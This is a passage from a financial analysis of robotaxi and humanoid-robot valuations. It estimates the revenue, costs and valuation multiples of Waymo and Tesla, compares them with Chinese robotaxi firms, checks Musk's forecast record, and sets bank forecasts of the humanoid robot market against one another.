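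These problems affect Waymo's value more than an equally serious mistake by an Uber driver would affect Uber's. Uber can remove the driver, but every Waymo car runs essentially the same software, so a fault in one gives regulators a reason to restrict all of them. Cruise lost its permits after a single crash, although its lack of candour probably did more damage than the crash. Waymo has a much longer safety record, which makes a complete shutdown less likely.

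Alphabet reports Waymo's finances only as part of Other Bets, a division that also contains an internet service and other projects. The division had $372 million of revenue and a $2.05 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The Alphabet division that houses Waymo brought in $372 million last quarter* (Hong, 2026). A year earlier the loss was $1.43 billion. Revenue has fallen from $388 million in the third quarter of 2024 even though Waymo's weekly rides have more than tripled, so most of the revenue must come from the other projects.

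A rough fare gives a better estimate of Waymo's own sales. *Waymo's Valuation Skyrockets 144% in 16 Months*, from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, cited reports that annual revenue had passed $350 million in early 2026. At 400,000 rides a week, that is about $17 a ride. At the same fare, Waymo's current 500,000 rides a week bring in about $440 million a year. Its $126 billion valuation is about 285 times that, compared with a reported multiple of 30 for Anduril.

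The $5 billion loan from October will cost more than $450 million a year in interest if the benchmark rate stays near 4%. That is about as much as Waymo's passengers pay in fares each year. Lenders were still keen, and Waymo increased the loan from the roughly $3 billion it first sought. The lenders presumably expect cash from the February round, or Alphabet, to cover the payments. If Waymo accounts for most of the loss at Other Bets, the $21 billion from the loan and the February round will last less than three years, so today's shareholders will probably be diluted further.

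### How many cars a $300 billion company needs

Waymo's 4,000 cars give about 500,000 rides a week. That is 125 per car, or about 18 a day and 6,500 a year. The table shows the yearly revenue per car at three average fares, and how many cars Waymo would need to be worth $300 billion. At a valuation of five times revenue, that would require $60 billion in yearly sales.

| Average fare | Revenue per car per year | Revenue from 20,000 cars | Cars needed for $60 billion |
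|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $52,000 | $1.0 billion | 1,150,000 |
| $17 | $110,000 | $2.2 billion | 540,000 |
| $20 | $130,000 | $2.6 billion | 460,000 |

Waymo's reported revenue implies the $17 fare. The other two fares are close to the Waymo and Tesla averages that the price-comparison app Obi found in the San Francisco area around the end of 2025. Waymo averaged $19.69, Tesla $8.17, Uber $17.47 and Lyft $15.47. Tesla's cars there still carried an employee.

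To earn $60 billion a year in fares, half of what riders now spend on Uber trips worldwide, Waymo would have to provide 3.5 billion rides at $17 each. That is roughly as many rides as Americans take with Uber and Lyft together, and it would require 27 times as many cars as Waymo plans to have at the end of 2027. Waymo would have that many in late 2032 if it doubled its fleet every year after 2027, or in about 2036 if it grew the fleet by half each year.

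Rides per car could increase. A car that gave 25 rides a day would bring in about $155,000 a year, and 390,000 cars would be enough. But taxi demand has peaks, so a fleet large enough for Friday evening is partly idle on Tuesday morning. Freeway trips, which include most airport runs, earn higher fares, so Waymo also loses some of its best customers because of California's ban.

The number of cars needed depends as much on the revenue multiple as on the fare. A $300 billion company needs about 240,000 cars at the software multiple of 11.4, but almost a million at Uber's multiple of 2.8. Even Uber's multiple is a generous guide for Waymo, because Uber's revenue in many places is only its share of the fare, whereas Waymo's is the whole fare. Uber is worth only about 0.6 times its gross bookings. Five times revenue therefore makes sense only if Waymo keeps a large part of the money that now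 goes to human drivers.

Investors who bought into Waymo at a $126 billion valuation in February and want a return of 15% a year need the company to be worth about $510 billion in 2036, before dilution. At five times revenue, that would require $102 billion a year in fares and about 920,000 cars.

### What it costs to run a robotaxi

Waymo does not publish its costs per car. Outside estimates for its older Jaguars reach $150,000 or more, including sensors. A newer model, the Ojai, has fewer sensors and a body from the Chinese car maker Zeekr, and Waymo has designed its own chip for its robotaxis. If a new car costs $100,000 and lasts five years, it costs $20,000 a year. At that price, the 16,000 cars in the expansion plan would cost $1.6 billion, well below the amount of the loan.

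The cars also have to drive to their next passenger. A Morgan Stanley forecast summarised by Longport implies about 114 million autonomous miles in the United States in 2025, nearly all of them Waymo's. Dividing by 15 million rides gives 7.6 miles per ride, including empty miles, or about 50,000 miles per car per year at today's pace. At an assumed 60 cents a mile for electricity, cleaning, repairs and insurance, each car costs about $30,000 a year to run.

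Remote staff help a car when its software cannot interpret a situation. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five employees, so at $60,000 each the cost is about $7,000 a year per car, and less in practice because about half of them work in the Philippines. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers for every car. At the same wage, that would be $90,000 a year per car, which is most of a Waymo car's current revenue. Cruise would have needed much better software before it made sense to expand.

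A Waymo car brings in $110,000 a year and costs about $60,000, including an assumed $10,000 for remote and roadside staff. The $50,000 difference is a margin of about 45% before engineering, mapping and the cost of opening new cities. With 4,000 cars, that comes to $200 million a year, while Other Bets loses about $8 billion. Waymo would need roughly 160,000 cars to cover a loss of that size.

A margin like this would justify a valuation of five times revenue, but it depends heavily on the fare. If competition lowered the average fare from $17 to $13, the surplus per car would fall by half. At Tesla's $8 fare, a car would lose about $8,000 a year. Halving the price of the vehicle would save only $10,000 a year. Riders currently pay somewhat more for Waymo's cars than for Uber's, which suggests that they like the service. The most important unknown in Waymo's valuation is whether they will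 still pay more when another driverless car is available for half the price.

### Chinese robotaxi companies

Chinese companies show how low costs can go. Baidu, the search company, says its RT6 robotaxi costs less than $30,000 to make. Pony.ai, a self-driving company listed in New York and Hong Kong, reported in late 2025 that its newest cars in Guangzhou each gave 23 rides and brought in 299 yuan (about $42) a day. That is about $15,000 a year per car, a seventh of Waymo's figure. Pony.ai said this covered the cost of running each car.

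The Chinese company Pony.ai was worth roughly $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in November 2025, with almost 1,000 robotaxis. WeRide, a competitor that listed the same day, was worth roughly $3 billion with about 750. That is about $7 million per car at Pony.ai and $4 million at WeRide, compared with about $42 million at Waymo in February 2026. Waymo was valued at six times as much per car as Pony.ai, and each of its cars took in seven times as much money. On this rough measure Waymo looks no more expensive than Pony.ai, though investors in both are assuming enormous growth.

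Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, more than half of Waymo's number a few months later. Yet all of Baidu, including its search engine and cloud business, was worth about $45 billion at the end of that year, so carrying many passengers without a driver isn't enough to make a company worth hundreds of billions. The comparison doesn't prove that Waymo is overpriced, because Chinese fares are a small fraction of American ones and foreign investors discount Chinese shares for political reasons.

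American rules keep Chinese driving software out of new cars from model year 2027, which protects Waymo at home but not abroad. *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* (Browning, 2026) describes a crowded European market. Uber already offers driverless rides in Zagreb with Pony.ai and plans to bring Pony.ai's cars to London, where the British company Wayve began supervised rides through Uber's app in September. WeRide and Uber have a permit to test in Madrid. Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, and the car maker Lucid have announced plans for 25,000 robotaxis across Europe, more than Waymo's target for its whole fleet, but have not built them.

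Uber's strategy could limit Waymo's profits even where Waymo's technology is better. If several companies can supply driverless cars, Uber can choose the cheapest and keep the customers. Waymo already offers rides through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta but uses its own app in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo would keep far more of each fare with its own app, which has succeeded in the cities where Waymo has been running longest.

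### Forecasts of the robotaxi share

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of American ride-hailing trips autonomous cars would provide. Their median forecast for 2030 was about 20%, compared with well under 1% at the end of 2024. If Americans take 4 billion ride-hailing trips in 2030, a 20% share would be 800 million rides. That would require about 120,000 cars at today's number of rides per car, and would bring in about $14 billion at $17 a ride.

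The experts forecast very fast growth, but their figure is still small compared with the old forecasts, even though it covers every operator. GM hoped for $50 billion in revenue from Cruise alone by then, and UBS expected $114 billion at Waymo. If Waymo had 70% of the rides, its revenue would be a little under $10 billion, and at the software multiple the company would be worth about $110 billion, less than it is now.

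Morgan Stanley expects autonomous vehicles to drive 16 billion miles in the United States in 2032, about 140 times the 2025 total, with Waymo and Tesla together providing about 70%. If Waymo provided half of that share, it would drive 5.6 billion miles and collect about $12.5 billion in fares at today's revenue per mile. An investor who bought in at a $126 billion valuation and wants 15% a year needs Waymo to be worth about $290 billion by 2032, or 23 times that revenue. Investors sometimes pay such multiples for companies that are still growing very quickly, as they did for Intuitive Surgical in early 2025.

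Forecasters of self-driving cars have mostly been too optimistic, but recent ones have better evidence because they can extrapolate from an existing service. They may even be too cautious. A cheap, safe ride could attract people who now drive themselves, much as Uber enlarged the taxi market. The panel was asked about a share of ride-hailing trips, which doesn't measure how much that market might grow. Investors who buy Waymo at $126 billion, though, are already paying for that kind of growth.

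## Tesla: how much of its value rests on robotaxis and humanoid robots

Tesla is worth about twelve times as much as Waymo, although it has far fewer driverless cars on the road. Its shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a filing with the American stock-market regulator, lists 3.95 billion shares, which gives a market capitalisation of about $1.53 trillion. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, will own some of those shares only if the company meets the targets in his pay award. Tesla used 3.54 billion shares to calculate its diluted earnings in the second quarter, and that count gives a value of $1.37 trillion. Either value is about seven times the $200 billion threshold.

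Tesla still earns most of its revenue from cars, which brought in 72% of its $103.6 billion in the year to September 2026. Services such as repairs, charging and used cars brought in 16%, and batteries for homes and power grids 12%. These shares combine third-quarter figures from 白 (2026), *特斯拉2026年三季度营收280亿美元，净利润下滑43%*, with figures for the three previous quarters from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Net profit for the year was $3.2 billion and the operating margin was 3.3%. Investors value Tesla at about 475 times its yearly profit and, after allowing for its cash and debt, about 14 times its revenue. American software companies have ten times Tesla's operating margin but are valued at 11.4 times revenue.

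Tesla's profit is low partly because it has chosen to spend more on research. Net profit fell 43% in the third quarter, and Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026) gives as reasons spending on AI and other research, more pay in shares and lower sales of regulatory credits, which Tesla sells to car makers that miss emissions rules. Research and development cost $2.76 billion in the quarter, 69% more than a year earlier. But the gross margin on Tesla's cars, excluding the credits, rose from 15.4% to 18.1%.

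### What the existing businesses are worth

A simple way to estimate what investors are paying for Tesla's future businesses is to value its existing ones as if other companies owned them, then subtract the total from Tesla's market value. Most car makers are worth less than a year's sales. At the end of 2025, General Motors was worth about 0.4 times its annual revenue, while Toyota and China's BYD were each worth roughly a year's revenue. The table values Tesla's car business at one times revenue and its battery business at the multiple for American machinery makers.

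The software multiple applies to Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and navigates while the driver watches the road. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, including people who paid once, up front. If all of them paid $99 a month, the US price at the start of 2026, Tesla would collect about $2.1 billion a year.

| Part of Tesla | Yearly revenue | Multiple | Value |
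|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | $75.0 billion | 1.0 | $75 billion |
| Batteries for homes and grids | $12.3 billion | 3.4 | $42 billion |
| Services | $16.3 billion | 1.0 | $16 billion |
| Driver-assistance software | at most $2.1 billion | 11.4 | $24 billion |
| Cash minus debt | – | – | $36 billion |
| Existing businesses | | | $193 billion |
| Market capitalisation, 21 October 2026 | | | $1,528 billion |
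| Left for future businesses | | | $1,335 billion |

About 87% of Tesla's market value is for businesses that barely exist yet, and this result does not depend much on the assumptions. With the smaller share count, it is 86%. Ignoring all research spending would raise yearly operating profit to about $12 billion, and at 15 times that profit the company would be worth $185 billion. For the car business to explain even half of the market value, it would have to be worth about 8.6 times its revenue, which is roughly what investors pay for Ferrari.

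If investors want 10% a year, the remaining $1.3 trillion has to become about $3.5 trillion in ten years. At the software multiple, that takes about $300 billion of revenue from robotaxis, humanoids and other new products, three times Tesla's current total revenue. At five times revenue, the multiple that Waymo might deserve with good margins, it takes almost $700 billion, close to Amazon's current sales. Strata Finance, an investor newsletter, estimates that a price of $319 a share requires about $625 billion of revenue as early as 2031. Its required return of 14% to 16% looks too high for a company with $45 billion in cash, but a lower rate would only give Tesla a few more years to reach that revenue.

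### How analysts divide the price

Analysts usually value Tesla with the sum-of-the-parts method. They forecast each business's profits as if it were a separate company, discount them at a rate that reflects the risk and sometimes reduce the result again for the chance of failure. They then add the values together and divide by the number of shares. This method requires analysts to put a value on the humanoid business, but that value is unreliable because a business without customers has no sales to extrapolate from.

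In early 2026 Morningstar raised its estimate of Tesla's fair value from $300 to $400 a share. *The transition from automaker to AI behemoth is underway but priced in*, a summary on the investors' site Simply Wall St, breaks down the same $400 and appears to follow Morningstar's analysis. It assigns $120 a share to robotaxis, $80 to Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and $70 to AI software, which most likely means the driver-assistance subscriptions. The remaining $130 covers cars, batteries, services and cash.

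Even the $130 a share depends partly on self-driving. It comes to about $460 billion, well over twice the value in the table above. Morningstar expects Tesla to deliver about 2.8 million cars in 2030, up from 1.64 million in 2025. In *Going Into Earnings, Is Tesla Stock a Buy* (2026), it attributes the growth to cheaper models and driver-assistance software.

Morgan Stanley was more cautious about Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Its target price of $425 at the end of 2025 included $60 for humanoids, or 14%, according to Gotrade's *Morgan Stanley Updates TSLA Forecast to $425*. The bank raised its target mainly because of Optimus but downgraded the shares as too expensive, CBT News reported. Its analyst expected car deliveries to fall 10.5% in 2026, to fewer than 1.5 million. Tesla had delivered 1.32 million by the end of September and will probably beat that forecast by around 20%. An error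 that large in a one-year forecast for an established product would suggest that the bank's value for humanoids has a very wide margin of error.

The best-known optimistic breakdown is from June 2024, when the investment firm ARK Invest, a Tesla shareholder, forecast a share price of $2,600 in 2029, with almost 90% of Tesla's value coming from robotaxis. As of 2026, Tesla's robotaxi service is tiny.

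At 3.54 billion shares, $60 to $80 a share values Optimus at $210 billion to $280 billion. That would put Tesla's humanoid business alone over the $200 billion threshold, though Tesla has not yet delivered an Optimus to a customer. To earn investors 10% a year from the lower figure, the business would have to be worth about $550 billion in ten years. At the machinery multiple, that requires $160 billion of yearly revenue, or eight million robots a year at the price of around $20,000 that Musk has suggested. At the software multiple, Tesla would need to sell about 2.4 million a year. Both numbers exceed the goal of one million a year for Tesla's first large factory line.

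Analysts' estimates of Tesla's value also tend to follow investor sentiment. Morningstar's fair value estimate was $250 a share until autumn 2025, when Morningstar raised it to $300 (*After earnings, is Tesla stock a buy, a sell, or fairly valued?*). In early January 2026 Morningstar's *Tesla* kept the estimate at $300 and attributed much of the share price to sentiment about robotaxis. Within weeks Morningstar raised the estimate to $400, partly because Tesla announced plans to mass-produce Optimus that year, which Morningstar had thought was several years away. By July the estimate was $450. Morningstar raised it again on 22 October, according to its *TSLA*, a day after Tesla reported quarterly operating profit 56% lower than a year earlier. Musk has since forecast large-scale production of Optimus for the end of 2027.

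### Robotaxis without a person on board

Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Driverless rides started there in January 2026, then in Dallas and Houston in April (Tesla, 2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a driver still sits behind the wheel. Tesla is preparing to open in Phoenix and Las Vegas.

Tesla doesn't publish how many of its cars run without anyone from the company on board, but their mileage allows an estimate. By the end of September these cars had driven almost two million miles, about eight times the total three months before. That means they drove about 1.75 million miles in the quarter, as much as 140 Waymo cars would. Their weekly mileage was growing by at least 10% a week, which suggests the equivalent of a little over 200 Waymo cars by the end of the quarter. If that growth has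 continued, the equivalent is now more than 500, compared with Waymo's actual fleet of about 4,000.

Two million miles is far too few to show that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. Tesla has probably earned only a few million dollars from those miles, because its fares are low. The breakdown above values the robotaxi business at $120 a share, or about $425 billion, which is more than three times Waymo's last valuation.

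Tesla's supporters expect it to overtake Waymo by building cars faster and more cheaply. Its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, entered production in Texas in the second quarter, and the factory has the equipment to make more than 125,000 a year. That is six times the fleet Waymo hopes to have at the end of 2027. Tesla uses cameras but no lidar and aims to make the Cybercab for less than $30,000.

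At Tesla's $8 fare, a robotaxi as busy as Waymo's would lose money if it also had Waymo's costs. It would make about $16,000 a year if the car cost $30,000 and lasted five years, and running it cost 40 cents a mile instead of the 60 cents Waymo might pay. At that profit per car, Tesla would need 1.3 million robotaxis to be worth $425 billion at 20 times operating profit. If it could charge $12 a ride, it would need 500,000.

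Tesla needs permission for the Cybercab before it can run a fleet of any such size. American safety standards are written for cars with driver controls. Tesla has self-certified that the Cybercab complies, and the federal regulator has sent it 21 questions about how the car does so, with answers due by 30 October. The alternative is an exemption, which has traditionally covered only 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. The Cybercab has carried passengers in Austin since 3 September, so over the next two years the regulator's view of Tesla's answers could matter more than the quality of the driving software.

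### Optimus in the factory

In October 2025, Tesla reported that it was installing its first production lines for Optimus, according to Axios' *Tesla posts record revenue but profit falls short* (2025). Tesla repeated this almost word for word in its July 2026 update. By then it had removed the Model S and X lines from its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for Optimus, and it planned to use the first robots to collect training data.

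Tesla had begun producing Optimus robots in Fremont by October 2026. It calls this an "early ramp" and gives no output target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*). The best outside figure is several hundred robots a week (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). At 400 a week, Tesla would make about 20,000 a year, or 2% of its goal.

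Making the robots may be the easier part. Lambert reported that the hands break, suppliers can't keep up and the software copes poorly with tasks it has not practised. In October Musk aimed to deliver robots to customers in late 2027 and named hands, durability and AI as the remaining problems (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). By December the target for large-scale production was also around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). Until then Tesla will mostly use the robots itself, which will give it data and practice but won't show that customers will pay for them.

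### Musk's forecasts and their record

Musk values Optimus far more highly than the analysts do. In September 2025 he wrote that it would eventually make up about 80% of Tesla's value, and a month later he called Optimus at scale "an infinite money glitch", according to Teslarati. At the annual meeting in June 2024 he said that the robot could help make Tesla a $25 trillion company. He imagined Tesla selling about 100 million robots a year at a profit of roughly $10,000 each, or $1 trillion, and investors paying a modest 20 to 25 times that. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and no company has ever earned even a fifth of $1 trillion in a normal year.

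His forecasts with dates are easier to check.

| Date of forecast | Musk's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car |
| March 2025 | About 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | No count from Tesla; outside estimates run from about 150 to a few hundred |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half of the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area only |
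| October 2025 | Eight to ten cities by the end of 2025 | Still the same two |
| October 2025 | Cybercab production in the second quarter of 2026 | Began in that quarter |
| October 2025 | An Optimus production line running by the end of 2026 | Running by October 2026 |

Tesla's documents do not confirm the figure of 150, but a company that was still installing its production lines in July 2026 is very unlikely to have made thousands of robots in 2025. The last two forecasts came true, though Longport noted that the Optimus date was a postponement. Musk seems fairly reliable at predicting a year ahead when a factory line will start, but unreliable at predicting when software will work well enough to use. His latest promise is about software. He wants every Tesla to drive itself by the end of 2027, according to *Tesla* (Schlegel, 2026), an article in a German investors' magazine.

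Musk also benefits personally from optimism about Tesla. His 2025 pay award gives him up to about 424 million more shares if Tesla's market value climbs in steps to $8.5 trillion and the company meets operating goals such as delivering a million robots. This gives him a strong incentive to make the company succeed, but also to keep its share price high.

### Supporters and critics

Tesla's supporters can point to sceptics who were badly wrong. In May 2019 Morgan Stanley's worst case for the shares was $10, or 67 cents after later stock splits, and many investors thought bankruptcy was possible. Tesla delivered 1.8 million cars in 2023 and has now delivered more than ten million in total. Musk forecast in 2014 that Tesla would make 500,000 cars in 2020, and it did. With $45 billion in cash, Tesla can afford several more years of losses on robots, which most humanoid start-ups cannot.

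This record is good evidence that Tesla can mass-produce a difficult machine once the design works. It is weaker evidence about robots, because electric cars already had buyers and needed no new kind of software. Tesla has also missed targets in its car business. It once aimed to sell 20 million cars a year by 2030, about seven times what Morningstar now expects.

Tesla's driving data may be worth less than the company's supporters think. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its software, but Waymo launched a driverless service years earlier after driving a small fraction of that distance. The data hardly helps with humanoids, because driving doesn't involve handling objects. Tesla is collecting data for Optimus from scratch, much as its competitors are for their robots.

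Critics think Tesla's share price reflects Musk's following more than the company's prospects. The shares gained 102% in 2023, 63% in 2024 and about 10% in 2025, CBT News reported, while yearly net profit fell from $12.6 billion in 2022 to $3.8 billion in 2025. Individual investors own an unusually large part of Tesla, and many of them admire Musk. But the same pattern would appear if well-informed investors had decided that self-driving was becoming more likely, as it was in those years. Tesla's driverless rides in six cities are an achievement that many critics did not expect, but it is doubtful whether they justify a $1.3 trillion valuation.

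### Share prices and the size of the robot market

Tesla's share price moves a lot for reasons unrelated to robots. By 3 December the shares had risen 14% since Musk said that Tesla and his rocket company SpaceX were studying a merger (Turner, *Tesla Shareholder Meeting*, 2026). On 7 December the companies ended their talks because they could not agree on a valuation, and Tesla's shares fell 8% before the market opened (International Business Times, *Tesla and SpaceX Won't Merge After All*, 2026), although there was no news that day about robotaxis or humanoids. At October's share price, 8% of Tesla's value is about $120 billion, almost as much as all of Waymo was worth in February.

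Tesla's share price also doesn't show whether investors are counting on a likely outcome or a remote but huge one. A value of $1.3 trillion today is consistent with a near-certain $3.5 trillion in ten years, or with a 14% chance of Musk's $25 trillion and an 86% chance that the new businesses come to nothing. Investors who hold the shares for the second reason think the robot market will probably disappoint.

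Optimists have more influence on the price than pessimists. Anyone who thinks Tesla will do well can buy shares, but someone who thinks it is overpriced has to borrow shares and sell them, and risks unlimited losses if the price keeps rising. Short sellers lost roughly $40 billion on Tesla in 2020 alone. Many sceptics have since avoided betting against the stock, so its price doesn't reflect their views.

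Even if investors were well informed, Tesla's share price would reflect the profit they expect to keep. That profit could be small in a huge market with many sellers, as Uber's was, or large in a modest market that Tesla dominated. A start-up that cites Tesla's market value as proof of demand for humanoids is relying on investors' hopes. Forecasts of how many robots customers will buy, and at what price, at least have assumptions that someone can check.

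## Bank forecasts of the humanoid robot market

In January 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast a humanoid robot market of $38 billion a year by 2035. That November Citi forecast a market of $7 trillion by 2050, about 180 times as large. Both banks had the same few prototypes as evidence. Most of the gap comes from the target year each bank chose, how many robots it expected people to use and which sales it counted.

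### What the banks expect

Goldman has published three main estimates, each several times the one before. Goldman Sachs' *Humanoid robot* forecast a market of at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years. About a year later, Du and Isayama (2024), in *Humanoid Robot*, raised the 2035 figure to $38 billion and quadrupled expected sales to 1.4 million robots a year. AI had improved faster than they expected, and the cost of building a humanoid had fallen by about 40% in a year. In August 2026 the bank raised its 2035 forecast again, to 6.5 million robots and about $138 billion, according to 龙's Chinese news report, *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. Goldman's first report also had a "blue-sky" figure of $154 billion for 2035, which assumed companies would completely overcome every problem of design, cost, technology and public acceptance. The bank's ordinary forecast is now within about 10% of that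 figure, although companies have not overcome those problems.

The expected customers have changed too. Du and Isayama tested demand by assuming that robots would take 5% to 15% of the jobs in car plants and four dangerous kinds of work. That came to 1.1 million to 3.5 million robots, about 45% of them in coal mines and 38% in car plants. By August 2026 Goldman expected warehouses, which were not in that test, to be the main early users. Although Goldman has raised its sales forecast for 2035 almost fivefold, it now expects widespread useful work to start later. In 2024 Du and Isayama thought that humanoids could pay for themselves in factories at some point between 2024 and 2027, assuming that a robot did twice the work of a person. In December 2026 the bank described 2027 to 2029 as a period of trials and expected large-scale commercial use only from 2030, according to 东方财富网's *高盛：具身智能行业或在2030—2035年迎商业化拐点*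 (2026).

Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts a market of about $5 trillion by 2050, with more than a billion robots in use. About 930 million of them would do simple, repetitive work for businesses, and 80 million would be in homes. The bank expects the price of a humanoid in rich countries to fall from about $200,000 in 2024 to $50,000 in 2050, and in poorer countries to as little as $15,000. By then, a third of American households with incomes above $200,000 would own a humanoid, compared with 3% of those earning $50,000 to $75,000.

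Citi expects fewer robots than Morgan Stanley but a larger market. *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024), a video about the bank's research, forecasts almost 650 million humanoids by 2050. Citi's market forecast works out at nearly $11,000 a year for each robot in use, more than twice Morgan Stanley's figure, so Citi must be assuming more expensive robots, faster replacement or more paid services. A month later, a longer Citi report with the same main title forecast 4 billion AI robots by 2050, but that total included machines that clean, drive and deliver.

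UBS expects about 300 million humanoids by 2050, with yearly sales of 86 million and a market of $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion (Zhang, 2025, *World to Have 300 Million Humanoid Robots by 2050, UBS Report Says*).

Bank of America forecasts the most robots, 3 billion by 2060, but gives no sales value for them. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) assumes that humanoids will replace 20% of industrial workers and 50% of service workers. One robot would do the work of 2.5 people in industry or 1.5 in services, and there would be about 0.7 robots per household. The paper also puts 65% of the robots in services and 32% in homes, which conflicts with the household assumption. The world already has more than 2 billion households, so 0.7 robots in each would come to at least 1.5 billion, or half the total. The analysts probably swapped the two labels, because Bank of America Institute's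 *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) puts 62% of the robots in homes.

In the table, the prices for Goldman and UBS are the market value divided by the number of robots sold. These prices are plausible for a robot alone, so both banks are probably counting only the machines.

| Forecast | Year | Robots | Price per robot | Adoption | What the value includes | Yearly market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
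| Goldman Sachs, January 2024 | 2035 | 1.4 million sold | $27,000 | 10–15% of jobs in car plants and dangerous work | robots | $38 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2035 | 6.5 million sold | $21,000 | warehouses, then car plants | robots | $138 billion |
| UBS, 2025 | 2050 | 86 million sold, 300 million in use | $16,000–20,000 | one robot per 32 people | robots | $1.4–1.7 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $15,000–50,000 | one per 10 people, 90% at work | robots, with a little software and service | $5 trillion |
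| Citi, 2024 | 2050 | 650 million in use | – | one per 15 people | – | $7 trillion |
| Bank of America, 2026 | 2060 | 3 billion in use | – | one per 3 people, 62% in homes | – | – |

### Why the totals differ

Nearly all of the difference between Goldman's and Morgan Stanley's forecasts comes from their end dates, 2035 and 2050. Goldman expects sales of 890,000 robots in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035. If sales grow steadily in between and a robot lasts five years, as Du and Isayama assumed, about 17 million humanoids will be in use at the end of 2035. Morgan Stanley expects 13 million, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). The two banks roughly agree about 2035, but Morgan Stanley then expects the number of robots to rise almost eightyfold by 2050.

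Forecasts for the same year differ mainly in how many robots they expect. For 2050, Morgan Stanley forecasts a market about three times the size of UBS's, with about three times as many robots. For 2035, *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), from the research firm Interact Analysis, forecasts sales of just over 700,000 humanoids and a market of about $15 billion. That implies a price of about $21,000 per robot, the same as in Goldman's latest forecast, so the ninefold difference between the two markets comes entirely from the number of robots.

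The largest uncertainty is how many humanoids will be in homes. Bank of America forecasts about 1.1 billion robots in workplaces in 2060, not far above Morgan Stanley's 930 million for 2050. But it also forecasts almost 1.9 billion in homes, 23 times Morgan Stanley's figure. Neither household forecast is based on sales data, because hardly any household has bought a humanoid yet.

The forecasts also depend on what they count. The Canadian bank RBC estimates $9 trillion for humanoid hardware by 2050 and another $3 trillion for software and services, according to *RBC flags $12 trillion opportunity as humanoid robots advance* (2025), so leaving out software and services would cut its total by a quarter. Morgan Stanley's summary includes repair and support in the $5 trillion in one place and adds them to it in another. Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050*,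 an article on a trade site, puts the hardware at $4.7 trillion, in which case the inconsistency would matter little. Counting other kinds of robot makes a much bigger difference, since Morgan Stanley forecasts $25 trillion for all robots, including robotaxis and drones.

Some forecasts give only an upper limit, so they can be wrong only if the market turns out larger. *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger, forecasts a market of "up to" $750 billion by 2035 and "up to" $4 trillion by 2050.

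At the machinery multiple, a robot maker needs $58 billion of yearly sales to be worth $200 billion. That is more than the whole 2035 market in Goldman's 2024 forecast. In Goldman's 2026 forecast, the company would need 42% of the market at the machinery multiple or 13% at the software multiple. In UBS's forecast for 2050, 4% of the market would be enough at the machinery multiple. But if investors want a return of 10% a year, even a company certain to be worth $200 billion in 2050 is worth only about $20 billion today.

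### Changing the assumptions

Once the number of robots in use stops growing, every sale replaces a robot that has worn out, and the size of the market follows from three numbers:

yearly market = robots in use ÷ years each robot lasts × price

Replacing a billion $25,000 robots every five years costs $5 trillion a year, which is Morgan Stanley's figure for the market. The table varies the inputs within plausible ranges, using UBS's 300 million robots as the low number, Morgan Stanley's range of prices for 2050, and lifetimes of five and ten years. Factory arms often last more than ten years, but humanoids have more moving parts, and their hands wear out quickly.

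| Robots in use | Life | Price | Robots sold a year | Yearly market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5 years | $25,000 | 200 million | $5.0 trillion |
| 300 million | 5 years | $25,000 | 60 million | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 billion | 5 years | $15,000 | 200 million | $3.0 trillion |
| 1 billion | 10 years | $25,000 | 100 million | $2.5 trillion |
| 300 million | 10 years | $15,000 | 30 million | $0.45 trillion |
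| 1 billion | 5 years | $50,000 | 200 million | $10 trillion |

Changing one input at a time moves the result by a factor of two to three, and changing all of them moves it by a factor of 22. The extremes are unlikely because the inputs depend on each other. A price of $50,000 could keep out most of a billion potential buyers, and a price of $15,000 would probably attract more than 300 million. Combining UBS's number of robots with the lifespan and price in the first row gives $1.5 trillion, the middle of UBS's own range.

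The formula also doubles the market if robots wear out in half the time. In practice, cutting a $25,000 robot's life from five years to two and a half would raise its cost from $5,000 to $10,000 a year, and many owners would go back to hiring people. A forecast that assumes both short lives and very wide adoption also assumes that customers will accept frequent replacement.

### How many humanoids companies sell now

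Estimates of worldwide humanoid robot sales in 2025 are fairly close. UBS put them at about 18,600, according to iTiger's *UBS Predicts Humanoid Robot Demand to Reach 30,000 Units by 2026*. Bank of America estimated 20,000 and Goldman 15,000 to 20,000. At $25,000 each, 20,000 robots would bring in half a billion dollars, about a ninth of what Intuitive Surgical brought in from surgical robots and their instruments in the first half of 2026.

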